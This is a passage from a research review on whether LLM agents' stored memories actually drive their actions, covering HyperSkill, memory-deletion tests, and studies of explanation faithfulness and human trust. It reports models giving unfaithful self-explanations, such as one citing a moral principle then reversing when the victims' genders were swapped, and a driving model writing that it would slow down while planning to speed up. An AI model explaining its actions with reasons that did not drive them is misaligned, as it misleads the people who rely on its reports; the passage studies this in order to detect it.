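where M is the whole memory. A program can log what recall returns and where each item came from. But π is a language model, so the step from the retrieved items to the action happens in the part that the panel considers unexplainable. In projective simulation, the walk through the graph continues all the way to the action. Here the readable part ends one step earlier. Tzitzikas and colleagues list the reproducible evaluation of explanations for agent actions among their open questions.

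### HyperSkill: a hyperedge for every task

*HYPERSKILL* (Xu, Yang and Huang, 2026) describes a memory that stores condensed experience as a hypergraph. Its nodes are either subtasks, which describe steps in a plan, or skills, which contain general advice about strategies to follow or mistakes to avoid. Each completed task adds one hyperedge, which joins the subtasks and skills from that trajectory and stores the task description and a short lesson.

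When a new task arrives, the system assembles the memory for it in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the task into a few subtasks. The program finds the stored subtasks most similar to this plan and retrieves every trajectory that contains one of them.
2. The program also compares the task description with the stored descriptions and lessons, and retrieves the closest trajectories.
3. It pools the two sets of trajectories and counts how many of them contain each skill. The skills with the highest counts are selected, with ties going to the skill most similar to the new task.
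4. It gives the selected skills and the lessons from all the retrieved trajectories to the agent, which keeps them for the whole task.

Suppose the search retrieves three trajectories. All three contain "cross-source validation" and one contains "unit conversion", so the two phrases have counts of 3 and 1. These counts are easy to check by hand. It is harder to see why the search chose those three trajectories, because the choice depends on similarity between embeddings produced by a neural network.

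A language model extracts the skills after a task is over, so a skill's presence in a hyperedge shows that the model drew this advice from the trajectory, not that the agent had the advice during the task. A high count therefore doesn't establish Xu and colleagues' interpretation that agents have repeatedly applied the skill in relevant tasks.

### The harlequin shrimp

One published example is a question from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that require web browsing and other tools. The question refers to a 2017 paper that recorded the length of a harlequin shrimp and a 2002 paper in which a shrimp of the same type ate a sea star. The answer is the size of the sea star as a percentage of the first shrimp's length.

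| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Plan | Read an attached file for data from both papers, then calculate the percentage |
| Retrieved lessons | Look for exact values in the original paper, searching by author and year; diagnose system errors before retrying a tool |
| Retrieved skills | Domain-specific query refinement; unit conversion |
| Retrieved mistake | Failing to divide a task into parts that can be checked |
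| What the agent did | Searched for both papers, read them, and found lengths of 4.5 cm for the shrimp and 1 cm for the piece of sea star |
| Answer | 1 / 4.5, or 22%, which is correct |

Xu and colleagues say that the advice on queries led the agent to use precise terms such as "total length" and "harlequin shrimp", and that the stored mistake led it to search for the two papers separately. This is plausible, but the question contains both terms and names both papers by author and year, so an agent with no memory might well have made the same searches.

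The stored record of this task is also inaccurate. HyperSkill takes the subtask nodes directly from the initial plan, so the new hyperedge describes reading an attached file. The published summary of the run begins with web searches and mentions no attached file. Someone who later reads the hypergraph as a history of the agent's actions would be mistaken about this task from the first step.

### Benchmark gains

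Xu and colleagues compared HyperSkill with ten other memory systems, using two older language models and three benchmarks: xBench (100 tasks), GAIA (165 tasks) and WebWalkerQA (170 tasks about navigating websites). The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Best other system | HyperSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, xBench | 54.0 | 59.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o, GAIA | 32.7 | 41.9 | 44.2 |
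| GPT-4o, WebWalkerQA | 46.5 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, xBench | 46.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, GAIA | 32.1 | 34.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, WebWalkerQA | 39.4 | 47.1 | 50.6 |

HyperSkill came first or tied for first every time, although some of its leads were only a few tasks. With Qwen3-30B, replacing the hypergraph with a simple similarity search over the same kind of skills lowered the score by 11 points on xBench but by only 1.2 points, or two tasks, on GAIA.

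The main experiments used the benchmarks' answer keys to label each trajectory a success or a failure. Such keys are usually unavailable outside benchmarks, so Xu and colleagues also tested a version in which GPT-4o judged its own results. They report that this version kept 88% to 97% of the original scores, but the gain over using no memory fell from 8.0 to 6.0 points on xBench, from 11.5 to 6.1 on GAIA and from 4.7 to 0.9 on WebWalkerQA.

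These results are good evidence that the memory as a whole improves performance. They don't show which entry helped with which task.

### What the drawings show

Xu and colleagues draw a small part of the hypergraph, covering six trajectories from xBench, and mark successes and failures differently. Most subtasks belong to a single trajectory, while skills such as "targeted database search" belong to several. Skills extracted from failures, such as "premature entity assumption", form a separate cluster. A drawing this small can be readable, and it shows which advice the model extracted from more than one task.

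The drawing can't show how the agent carried out a task, because a hyperedge is an unordered set. It also can't show which skills the agent received beforehand, because the new hyperedge contains only the plan and the skills extracted afterwards. A reader who sees a successful trajectory linked to a skill could easily assume that the skill led to the success, when the skill may have been extracted from that trajectory.

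Other charts show that as the memory grows, the number of subtasks rises roughly in line with the number of tasks, while the number of skills rises more slowly because the system keeps combining similar ones.

### When the memory is no longer the history

HyperSkill combines skills in two ways. If a new skill is almost identical to an existing one, the program merges it into the existing one straight away. After every tenth of the benchmark's tasks, it also looks for related skills to consolidate. For each pair of skills i and j, it calculates

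W(i, j) = min(γᵢ, γⱼ) × Σ 1/|V_e|

where γ is a skill's utility score, the sum covers the trajectories that contain both skills, and |V_e| is the number of nodes in each of those trajectories. Two skills with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 that share trajectories of four and five nodes get 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/5) = 0.225. The program then adjusts each skill's embedding towards those of the skills it is strongly connected to. If two adjusted embeddings are similar enough, a language model writes one broader skill to replace both, and every trajectory that contained either skill now contains the new one.

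Suppose trajectory 5 produced the advice to search a specialized database, and trajectory 40 the advice to check a figure against a second source. After a merge, both trajectories contain a skill that includes both pieces of advice. The agent now seems to have learned from trajectory 5 to check its figures, even if it never checked anything in that task.

Pruning removes more of the history. The program deletes any node that it has retrieved at least three times and that has a utility below 0.2, and removes it from every trajectory that contained it. If bad advice caused several failures and was then pruned, an investigator who looked only at the current graph would find the failures but not the advice.

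Both operations are useful in practice, since HyperSkill performed worse when Xu and colleagues switched pruning off. But Tzitzikas and colleagues warn more generally that an over-compressed summary can erase an exception that applied only at a certain time. One solution is to save every change, as in the dynamic hypergraph that LeMaitre and colleagues proposed for training histories. Another is to keep the original entries when adding summaries.

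*Remembering Through Change* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the second approach in MHG-Mem, a hypergraph memory for agents that handle text and images. MHG-Mem has separate nodes for individual facts, for each mention of a person or thing, and for changes over time. When the program decides that two mentions refer to the same person or thing, it groups them with a hyperedge but keeps both. If a language model then summarizes how that person or thing changed, another hyperedge links the summary to the facts it is based on. Each fact points to the original conversation and images.

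In one example, a user is renovating a living room, and the agent has to identify a colour scheme the user did not adopt. The memory contains a summary of how the candidate paint colour changed from sage green to terracotta. The agent follows links from the summary to two facts, then opens the source images to check the colours before it answers. Someone could follow the same links to find a mistake in the summary. A merged HyperSkill entry, by contrast, no longer contains the original wording.

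MHG-Mem's average score over three benchmarks was 8.2 to 10.0 points higher than the strongest competitor's, depending on which of three language models was used. The links from summaries to facts added 1.6 points, and removing the tool for opening the original sources lowered the score by 3.4. The links therefore improve the answers as well as preserving the record. But Tang and colleagues measured the quality of the answers and the memory, and a correct answer with a correct source doesn't show that the model relied on that source. MHG-Mem also mostly stores facts about the user's world, whereas a record of how an agent's skills developed would need similar links from each merged skill to the skills it came from.

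### Credit for everything retrieved

HyperSkill's utility score determines what the agent will remember, so it can look like a measure of how much each memory has helped. The formula, with the published settings, is

γ = 0.7 × (successes / retrievals) + 0.3 × (1 − (T − T_min) / (T_max − T_min))

where T is the average number of steps in the tasks for which the program retrieved the item, and T_min and T_max are the smallest and largest step counts. After each task, the program updates every item it retrieved for that task. In the shrimp example, the advice about converting units received as much credit as the advice about queries, even though both lengths were already in centimetres.

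With GPT-4o, the agent completed 44% of the GAIA tasks. A useless skill that the program retrieved at random would therefore also have a success rate of about 44%. That rate would add 0.31 to the skill's utility, which is enough by itself to keep the skill above the pruning threshold of 0.2.

The score also depends on which tasks the agent retrieves an item for. The example below uses invented success rates to compare a valuable warning for hard tasks with a useless tip for easy ones.

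| | Warning for hard tasks | Tip for easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without the item | 5% | 60% |
| Success rate with the item | 15% | 60% |
| Average length, from shortest (0) to longest (1) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Utility | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Result after three or more retrievals | Deleted | Kept |

The warning triples the chance of success, but the program deletes it. The program would have to compare similar tasks with and without the warning to detect its value.

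*When to Forget* (2026) notes that ordinary reinforcement learning can pass credit backwards through a sequence of actions, but memories retrieved at the same moment have no such sequence. The paper proposes scoring each memory by the outcomes that follow its retrieval. If the program always retrieves two memories together, however, they get the same score, even if one is essential and the other useless.

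*MemQ* (2026) addresses the related problem that one memory may help the agent write another. It records these links and passes credit back along them, so an early memory can receive credit for a much later success. This improved performance on eight benchmarks. The links record where a memory came from, but the evidence that MemQ's scores reflect a memory's value is that they were associated with later success, and HyperSkill's scores could be associated with it too.

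### What the agent received and what it used

A log of retrieved memories is the most direct evidence of what an agent remembered during a task. Unlike the success counts of Cruz and colleagues, the retrieved text is part of the model's input when it computes an action. But the model also has its trained weights, the question, its latest observation and its last few steps, so a retrieved memory may have no effect on the action. Similarly, the text-adventure agent HEX-RL could choose an action without relying on the facts it highlighted.

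HyperSkill's log is also too coarse to explain a single action. The agent receives its memories once and keeps them until the task ends, so the log is the same for all seven steps of the shrimp task and can't show why the agent searched at one step and calculated at another.

Comparing the advice with the agent's behaviour doesn't show whether the advice influenced the agent, because the advice is so general that a capable model might follow it anyway. The language model that extracts a skill is instructed to leave out names and other details of the task, so it produces advice such as breaking a question into steps or preferring official sources.

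In another published example, the agent had to compare two civilizations in the video game *Age of Empires IV*. It had retrieved advice to explore a website thoroughly before using external search. Xu and colleagues conclude that this advice stopped it from using external search immediately. The agent did open the game's official site first, but its first two steps also included a general web search, and it eventually got the details from a fan wiki. The advice may have delayed the external searches or had no effect. Finding out would require running the task again without the advice.

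### Asking the agent why

An agent built on a language model can also give its own explanation of a decision. It might write, "I searched for the authors' names because I remembered that this works for academic papers." A retrieval log can show whether the agent had such a memory, and so expose an invented one, but it can't show that the memory led to the search. The model has the memory in its context when it writes the explanation, so it can cite the memory whether or not it affected the search.

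*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers contain useful information. Eighteen models answered questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question with one or two details changed, once with the explanation and once without it. The 7,000 pairs of questions covered health, business and ethics.

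The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

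About 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

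Mayne and colleagues treat an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict related behaviour. An explanation can do this without describing the computation that produced the answer, so they also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations improved prediction more, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. The difference suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about itself that an outside model lacks. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanations came from a model that had no access to the original computation and could only suggest a plausible reason.

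These were choices between two answers. Foutter and colleagues examined a case where the model also has to act. They trained driving models in several ways. Each response contained a description of the scene, a justification, a named manoeuvre and a planned path. They used another language model to judge whether these parts agreed with one another in responses to about 20,000 scenes.

| Training | Everything consistent | Justification fits named manoeuvre | Justification fits path |
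|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations only | 27.7% | 95.1% | 43.2% |
| Also rewarded for accurate paths | 43.4% | 95.5% | 59.1% |
| Also rewarded for accurate paths and consistency | 61.4% | 97.3% | 71.1% |

The written justification nearly always agreed with the written manoeuvre but much less often with what the car would actually do, though rewarding consistency helped.

The researchers also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes. The best model responded appropriately to the hazard in its text in 18.2% of scenes and in its path in 31.8%. It did both, with the text giving the hazard as the reason, in only five scenes (7.6%). If the text and path were independent, both would be appropriate in about four scenes by chance. When shown a cyclist, another model wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up.

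The models in these two studies had no stored memories, but an agent that has them could be tested in much the same way. The agent would explain an action by citing a memory, and an observer would use the explanation to predict what the agent would do without that memory. If the agent really searched for the authors' names because of the stored advice, its searches should change when the advice is removed.

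## Changing the memory to see whether behaviour changes

If we remove the advice about authors' names and run the task again, the result can be hard to interpret, because a language-model agent may act differently on a second run even if its memory hasn't changed.

### How to run the test

The tester changes one part of the memory and keeps the model, its settings, the task and the other entries the same. There are four common changes:

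- Deleting an entry removes both the text and its heading.
- Emptying it removes the text but keeps the heading, in case the agent responds to the format of the prompt and not to the content.
- Corrupting it damages the content, for example by reversing an instruction.
- Swapping it puts in an entry from another task, with a similar length and style but the wrong content.

If m is the original memory and m′ is the altered one, the effect on the probability of action a after observation o is

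π(a | o, m) − π(a | o, m′)

In projective simulation, one can calculate this difference exactly from the weights. For a language-model agent, testers usually estimate it by repeating the run and counting how often the agent takes the action. If the agent takes it about half the time, 20 runs with each memory give the estimated difference a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a difference of 15 points could easily be due to chance. With 200 runs each, the standard error falls to 5 points.

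Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, measured how much an agent's results vary between identical runs. They ran an agent without memory three times on each task in eight test suites and took the majority result as its usual outcome. When they ran it again under the same conditions, it failed 9.7% of the time on tasks it usually solved. A tester who deleted a memory entry and ran each task only once might blame the deletion for such failures.

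The timing of the change matters too. Suppose the agent reads the advice about authors' names, copies it into its plan and carries out the search at step five. Deleting the stored advice just before step five may have no effect, because the plan still contains it. Restarting the task without the advice removes both copies, but by step five the agent may be in a different situation and have no comparable decision to make.

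### Need, sufficiency and backup routes

Deleting an entry tests whether the agent needed it. Inserting an entry into a memory that lacks it tests whether the entry is enough to produce the behaviour, given everything else the agent has. The two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose an agent has to open a locked file, and its memory contains two notes about the password.

| Notes in memory | Each note has the whole password | Each note has half the password |
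|---|---|---|
| Both | Opens the file | Opens the file |
| First only | Opens the file | Fails |
| Second only | Opens the file | Fails |
| Neither | Fails | Fails |

If two notes in an agent's memory each contain the whole password, deleting either one doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so both look irrelevant even though the agent must have used one of them. Adding either note to an empty memory reveals its effect. If each note contains only half the password, deleting either one shows that the agent needs both, but adding just one to an empty memory has no effect.

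A positive insertion test shows that a note can produce the action, but the agent may have relied on the other copy in the original run.

What the model learned in training is the hardest backup to remove. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) compares memory research on brains and language models, and concludes that nobody can yet delete one complete memory from either without changing related knowledge. A tester who erases a note about checking official sources from a text file can't erase the same habit from the model's weights. The tester can instead replace the note with the opposite advice and see whether the agent follows it, or test with information the model couldn't have learned, such as an invented customer's address.

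### Raw examples and condensed advice

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies such changes to four memory systems. It calls an agent faithful to its experience if changing that experience significantly changes the agent's behaviour.

| System | What the memory holds | When it grows |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Successful past runs and general insights | Before the test |
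| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Past questions with their answers, and reusable tips | During the test |
| ReasoningBank | Condensed strategies only | During the test |
| G-Memory | Curated runs, a team of agents' own runs, and insights | During the test |

The nine benchmarks covered factual questions, mathematics, household tasks and websites. For raw experience, the researchers emptied the stored runs, shuffled the steps within them or replaced them with runs from unrelated tasks. For condensed experience, they emptied the advice, corrupted it, or replaced it with irrelevant statements ("Art expresses human creativity and emotion") or strings of symbols. They also removed each kind of experience completely.

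Changing raw experience usually lowered the scores substantially, while changing condensed experience usually made little difference. G-Memory's results in ALFWorld, the simulated household, are typical.

| Model | Change to the memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | None | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | Curated runs replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Agents' own runs emptied | 71.6% |
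| Qwen3-235B | Condensed advice replaced with symbols | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Steps in agents' own runs shuffled | 47.0% |

There were 134 tasks, so Qwen3-235B completed 41 fewer with irrelevant examples but only one fewer with symbols in place of advice.

The large drops show that the agents read the examples, but not that they needed them. A run from another task can mislead an agent, and an agent that imitates a shuffled run may take its own steps in the wrong order. Emptying the examples avoids both problems. In the table, agents completed only nine fewer tasks after this change, but it emptied only their own runs, not the curated ones.

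Raw examples may have drawn attention away from the advice, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the content of the advice also mattered little in ReasoningBank, which has no raw examples. On four groups of website tasks, removing all of ReasoningBank's advice lowered the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. But replacing the advice with irrelevant statements or symbols made little difference, and sometimes the agent did slightly better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may benefit more from the presence or style of a block of text than from its meaning. Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen models also showed little sensitivity to the content.

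Larger models didn't remove the difference either. In ExpeL, the model that uses the insights also writes them, so a better model should have better insights. Across six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones completed more tasks but still relied much more on raw examples than on insights.

In the published example of the corruption test, the researchers inserted error labels into two pieces of advice about refining a search but left most of the wording intact. An agent could still follow this advice, so an unchanged score doesn't mean that the agent ignored it. The tests with irrelevant statements and symbols don't have this weakness.

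### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why condensed experience has so little effect, one of which is that it is often vague or wrong. To investigate, they looked at website tasks that an agent completed without the advice but failed with it. The advice had distracted the agent from its goal, led it to rely on incorrect assumptions about the site, or made it jump to a conclusion. Distraction accounted for 62% to 79% of these failures with Qwen3-32B, depending on the group of tasks, and 19% to 45% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

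In one of these cases, a customer asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order, including shipping. The agent's memory included advice not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent cited this advice, didn't open the details and gave $2,126.32, the total for a different order. Without the memory, it opened the cancelled order and correctly answered $365.42.

Such failures support the claim that condensed advice can be poor, but they are evidence against the claim that agents ignore it, since an agent that goes wrong because of a stored rule has used that rule.

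The second proposed cause is a bias in how the model processes its input. The researchers divided the input into instructions, condensed experience, raw experience and the current run, and used gradients to estimate how much each part influenced the output. Condensed experience consistently had little influence, raw experience had a moderate amount, and the current run dominated the model's later layers.

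However, these measurements come from just before the agent's final action. If a piece of advice had shaped the plan at the start, its influence might by then have reached the model through the current run. In some tests, an empty advice section also received more attribution in the early layers than the advice itself, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model is using the content.

The third cause is that some tasks don't require stored experience. On 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, Qwen3-32B answered 62 correctly with its normal memory and 63 to 65 after each change to the raw examples or the condensed advice. On a similar benchmark, MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B went from 37 correct answers to 44 when symbols replaced the advice. The raw examples were no more necessary than the advice here, so any difference in how much the agent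 needs them depends on the task.

### The same score with different actions

Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of behaviour, but their main measure is the proportion of tasks completed. An agent might complete 60 of 100 tasks both before and after a change to its memory, even if ten of the tasks it completes are different. It might also complete the same tasks through different actions. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that the memory had no effect.

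Lee and colleagues looked for effects that an average could hide. They collected 355 runs in which an agent using one of various memory systems failed a task that it had solved in all three runs without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one, found where they first diverged and judged the cause. It attributed 184 of the failures (52%) to a memory item that the agent had followed. The memory system ExpeL accounted for 101 of the failures, and the model attributed 49 of those to a memory item. In one household task, the agent failed after following an incorrect ExpeL rule that the task was finished once an object was beside a lit lamp.

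The judge's attributions suggest that condensed rules influence ExpeL agents more often than the small changes in average scores imply. However, nobody tested these attributions by rerunning the tasks with only the suspected item removed.

A better test of an explanation would check whether changing the memory changes the specific behaviour the explanation mentions. If an agent explains a search by citing advice about authors' names, the tester should count searches for authors' names, whether or not the agent finds the answer.

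This also limits what we can learn from tests designed to improve performance. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes estimating whether each candidate memory would improve an answer, then withholding those that appear neutral, unstable or harmful. This is a sensible way to choose memories, but a memory that made an answer worse can still be the reason the agent gave that answer.

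### Erasing notes from agents on an island

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) erased specific knowledge and measured skills that depended on it. Thirteen agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours on a separate copy of a simulated island, with no assigned task. Each island had hills, a high point called the Spire, 12 blocks, a rock and a ring. The agents recorded events in one file, and knowledge and techniques in another. Their context and the island reset every hour, but the files remained.

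The researchers then gave each agent four one-hour tasks and compared it with agents whose files were still blank. Experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, and new ones put 3.5. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the 13 new ones. Both groups used the same model, so the comparison works like an insertion test of the memory as a whole.

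For the deletion tests, Cloos and colleagues chose three agents and erased every mention of one technique or belief from both of an agent's files. They ran the original and edited versions five times on each of the four tasks.

| Agent | What the researchers erased | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Throwing the rock hard creates extra blocks | Towers fell from six to two on average |
| 7 | A false belief that blocks must be thrown, not placed, to build towers | The agent built taller towers |
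| 1 | Jumping before a throw sends a block higher | Time to land a block on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes |

The result for Agent 2 closely matches what the technique does. The island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two five-block towers, and the agent built two towers once it no longer had the instructions for making more blocks. Its scores on the other tasks didn't change significantly, though they would probably have fallen too if the edit had simply damaged the files.

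Agent 7 built low towers because its memory held the false belief that the island's blocks could not be stacked by placing them. An explanation that cited this belief would still faithfully describe why the agent built badly.

Agent 1's results show why it helps to measure more than one outcome. Without the throwing technique, the agent took much longer to throw a block onto the Spire but put more objects there in a separate task. Cloos and colleagues think it went back to placing objects by hand, which is slower but more reliable. A tester who measured only the number of objects would have concluded that the technique was harmful.

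Erasing every mention of a technique removes backup copies within the two files, but an agent can still rediscover the technique during the hour. At least one new agent rediscovered how to make extra blocks. Rediscovery would make a memory look less necessary than it was, so it can't explain the large effects in the table.

The tests have other limits. The five runs all used one agent's history, so they don't show how often such edits would work on other agents. With five runs of each version, the statistical test can detect an effect only if the two sets of scores barely overlap, so it could have missed moderate side effects on the other tasks. The edits also removed many passages at once, so they can't show which passage the agent relied on for a particular throw.

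All three edits were deletions. Agent 12 would be a good candidate for an insertion test, because it never reached a platform and never recorded the jumping technique that other agents used to do so. Adding the technique to its file would show whether the missing note was the reason.

### Correct values that agents don't use

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) measured how often agents act on correct information they have retrieved, in simulated customer support, IT operations and personal assistance tasks. In the hardest tasks, a user gives the agent a value, such as a refund amount, and changes it in a later session. The agent then has to use the latest value in another session.

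A program checked that the agent couldn't find the value anywhere except in its memory. Without memory, the agent completed none of the tasks that depended on a stored value. This deals with the backup problem, because a correct value in the agent's action almost certainly came from memory.

When the memory retrieved past sessions by similarity, the retrieved text contained the latest value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The agent may have used the value slightly more often than that, because the program that searched for it sometimes missed it when the agent had changed its format. A person who checked 100 cases from the study disagreed with the program on seven, each time because the program had missed a value the agent used.

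In the other 25 cases, the retrieved text often contained both the old value and the new one, and the agent sometimes chose the old one or asked the user. An agent that chose the old value was still acting on its memory, but a log showing only that the correct value was available would make it look as if the agent had ignored its memory.

Mishra and Mishra also tried one set of tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. When given the full record of past sessions, the model sometimes quoted the latest refund amount but refused to pay it. It noted that the amount came only from its own messages repeating what the user had said, and asked for a supervisor's approval. The program would count this as not using the memory, but the memory appears to have been why the model refused.

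### Agents that copy similar cases

Earlier evidence suggested that agents depend heavily on stored examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied one agent that wrote code to answer questions about health records, one that planned paths for a car and one that identified attacks on a network. The more similar a new task was to a retrieved one, the more similar the agent's output was to the output stored with that task, a pattern they call experience-following.

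The correlation alone doesn't show that the agents copied. Two similar traffic situations usually require similar driving, so the outputs might match even if the agent never used the stored example. Xiong and colleagues provided stronger evidence by replacing the driving agent's stored paths, which it had planned itself, with the correct ones, without changing which situations it retrieved. This immediately changed its success rate. Adding errors to the initial memory made performance fall rapidly within 500 tasks.

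They also varied which new runs the agents could store. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| Runs in memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial examples only | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All new runs added | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Only correct new runs added | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything made the first two agents perform worse than storing nothing new, as expected if they copied their own mistakes. The memory made much less difference to the agent that identified network attacks.

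For some stored cases, the agents' outputs differed considerably from the stored outputs even when the tasks looked alike. The researchers deleted records that had repeatedly preceded poor results, and many of those were cases like this. Retrieving a very similar case is therefore a reason to suspect that an agent copied it, but not proof.

### Why the results differ

The agents that copied past cases had raw examples, so their results agree with those of Zhao and colleagues. The island agents' results seem to contradict those findings, because their notes are condensed experience and erasing them had large effects. The edits covered both files, but the island agents relied on short written notes: at the start of each session they received the whole knowledge file and only a one-line summary of each past event.

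The form of the memory is probably less important than whether it contains specific information that the agent can't easily get elsewhere.

| Memory | Specific? | Easy to get elsewhere? | Effect of changing or removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make extra blocks on the island | Yes | No | Large |
| An invented customer's refund amount | Yes | No | Large, although agents don't always use it |
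| Examples of household tasks | Yes | Partly | Often large |
| Examples for questions about Wikipedia facts | Yes | Yes, from training | Small |
| Advice to refine a search | No | Yes, from training | Small on average, but sometimes harmful |

This pattern comes from studies with different models, tasks and measures, so it needs a direct test. One could store the same technique as a full example, as a specific instruction and as a general tip, then erase each in turn.

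It may also matter when an agent receives its memory. In most of the systems above, the agent gets advice at the start, whether or not it needs help. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, let agents request stored experience during a task. When the researchers removed the content of the experience that agents requested, scores fell in all 12 comparisons, by 1.3 to 8.0 percentage points. With ReasoningBank, which holds only condensed advice, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's completion rate on household tasks fell from 91.8% to 86.6%.

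So condensed advice can affect results when an agent asks for it, though part of the drop could come from asking for help and receiving nothing, which may disrupt the agent. When using this system for the household tasks, GPT-5.2 never asked for advice, while the smaller Qwen3-32B asked about twice per task. The stored advice could therefore help explain Qwen3-32B's actions in these tasks, but not GPT-5.2's.

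If the pattern holds, deleting one of HyperSkill's general skills, such as refining a search query, would often make little difference, and citing that skill as the reason for a search would usually be wrong.

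## When people trust the explanation and the memory is wrong

Suppose an assistant books a flight with Alder Air and tells the customer, "I chose Alder because it's your usual airline." This could mislead the customer in two ways. The explanation is unfaithful if the assistant actually just took the first flight in the search results, even if Alder is the customer's usual airline. If the assistant did act on its memory but the customer switched airlines last month, the explanation is faithful but the memory is false. The island agent had this second problem when it built low towers because it wrongly believed it had to throw its blocks.

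These problems need different checks. If a tester changes the stored airline and the assistant still books Alder, the explanation was unfaithful. The same test can't reveal a false memory, because an assistant that relies on one will also change its booking when the stored airline changes. Somebody has to compare the memory with the facts, here by asking the customer.

### Accepting what the chart shows

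Data scientists should be among the people best able to question an explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 of them a model that used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with charts of how each input affected the prediction. They had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the age of some high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age.

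Only four of the 11 noticed that something was wrong with the ages. One of the others commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The charts accurately showed that the model predicted higher incomes at 38. It made this prediction because it had learned from false data, but participants took the charts as evidence about the world.

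The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them unfaithful charts, in which the least important inputs appeared under the names of the most important ones. This group had less confidence in the model, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how reasonable they found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for use. Across both groups, about two-thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

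### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to entrance-exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong, and they chose questions that most participants couldn't solve themselves. They divided participants into five groups of 25 and showed each group different material with the answers.

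| Material shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that both the written reasoning and the one-sided argument make people accept answers, right or wrong. The table supports this only for the one-sided argument, since the written reasoning barely changed how often people accepted wrong answers. Arguments for and against seem to work best, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

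Participants also said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the written reasoning. But a different model wrote the one-sided arguments after the AI had answered, so they couldn't show how the AI had reached its answer.

### Why ratings don't measure faithfulness

As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people who rate an explanation can't judge its faithfulness, because they can't see the computation behind it. Ratings may not even distinguish an informative explanation from an empty one. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start claiming a US Social Security pension. After each of ten practice problems, one group received a useful reason, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A second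 group read only that the best age produces the most benefits, and a third received no explanation.

On ten further problems without help, people who had seen useful explanations were off by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 years for those who had seen empty ones and 2.9 years for those who had seen none. The difference between the useful and empty groups was statistically significant, but people in both were equally satisfied with the program. The explanations described the pension rules, not a program's reasoning, so the study tested only whether satisfaction reflects an explanation's content. Content is easier to judge than faithfulness.

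The same problem appears when people try to understand agents. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different goals: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

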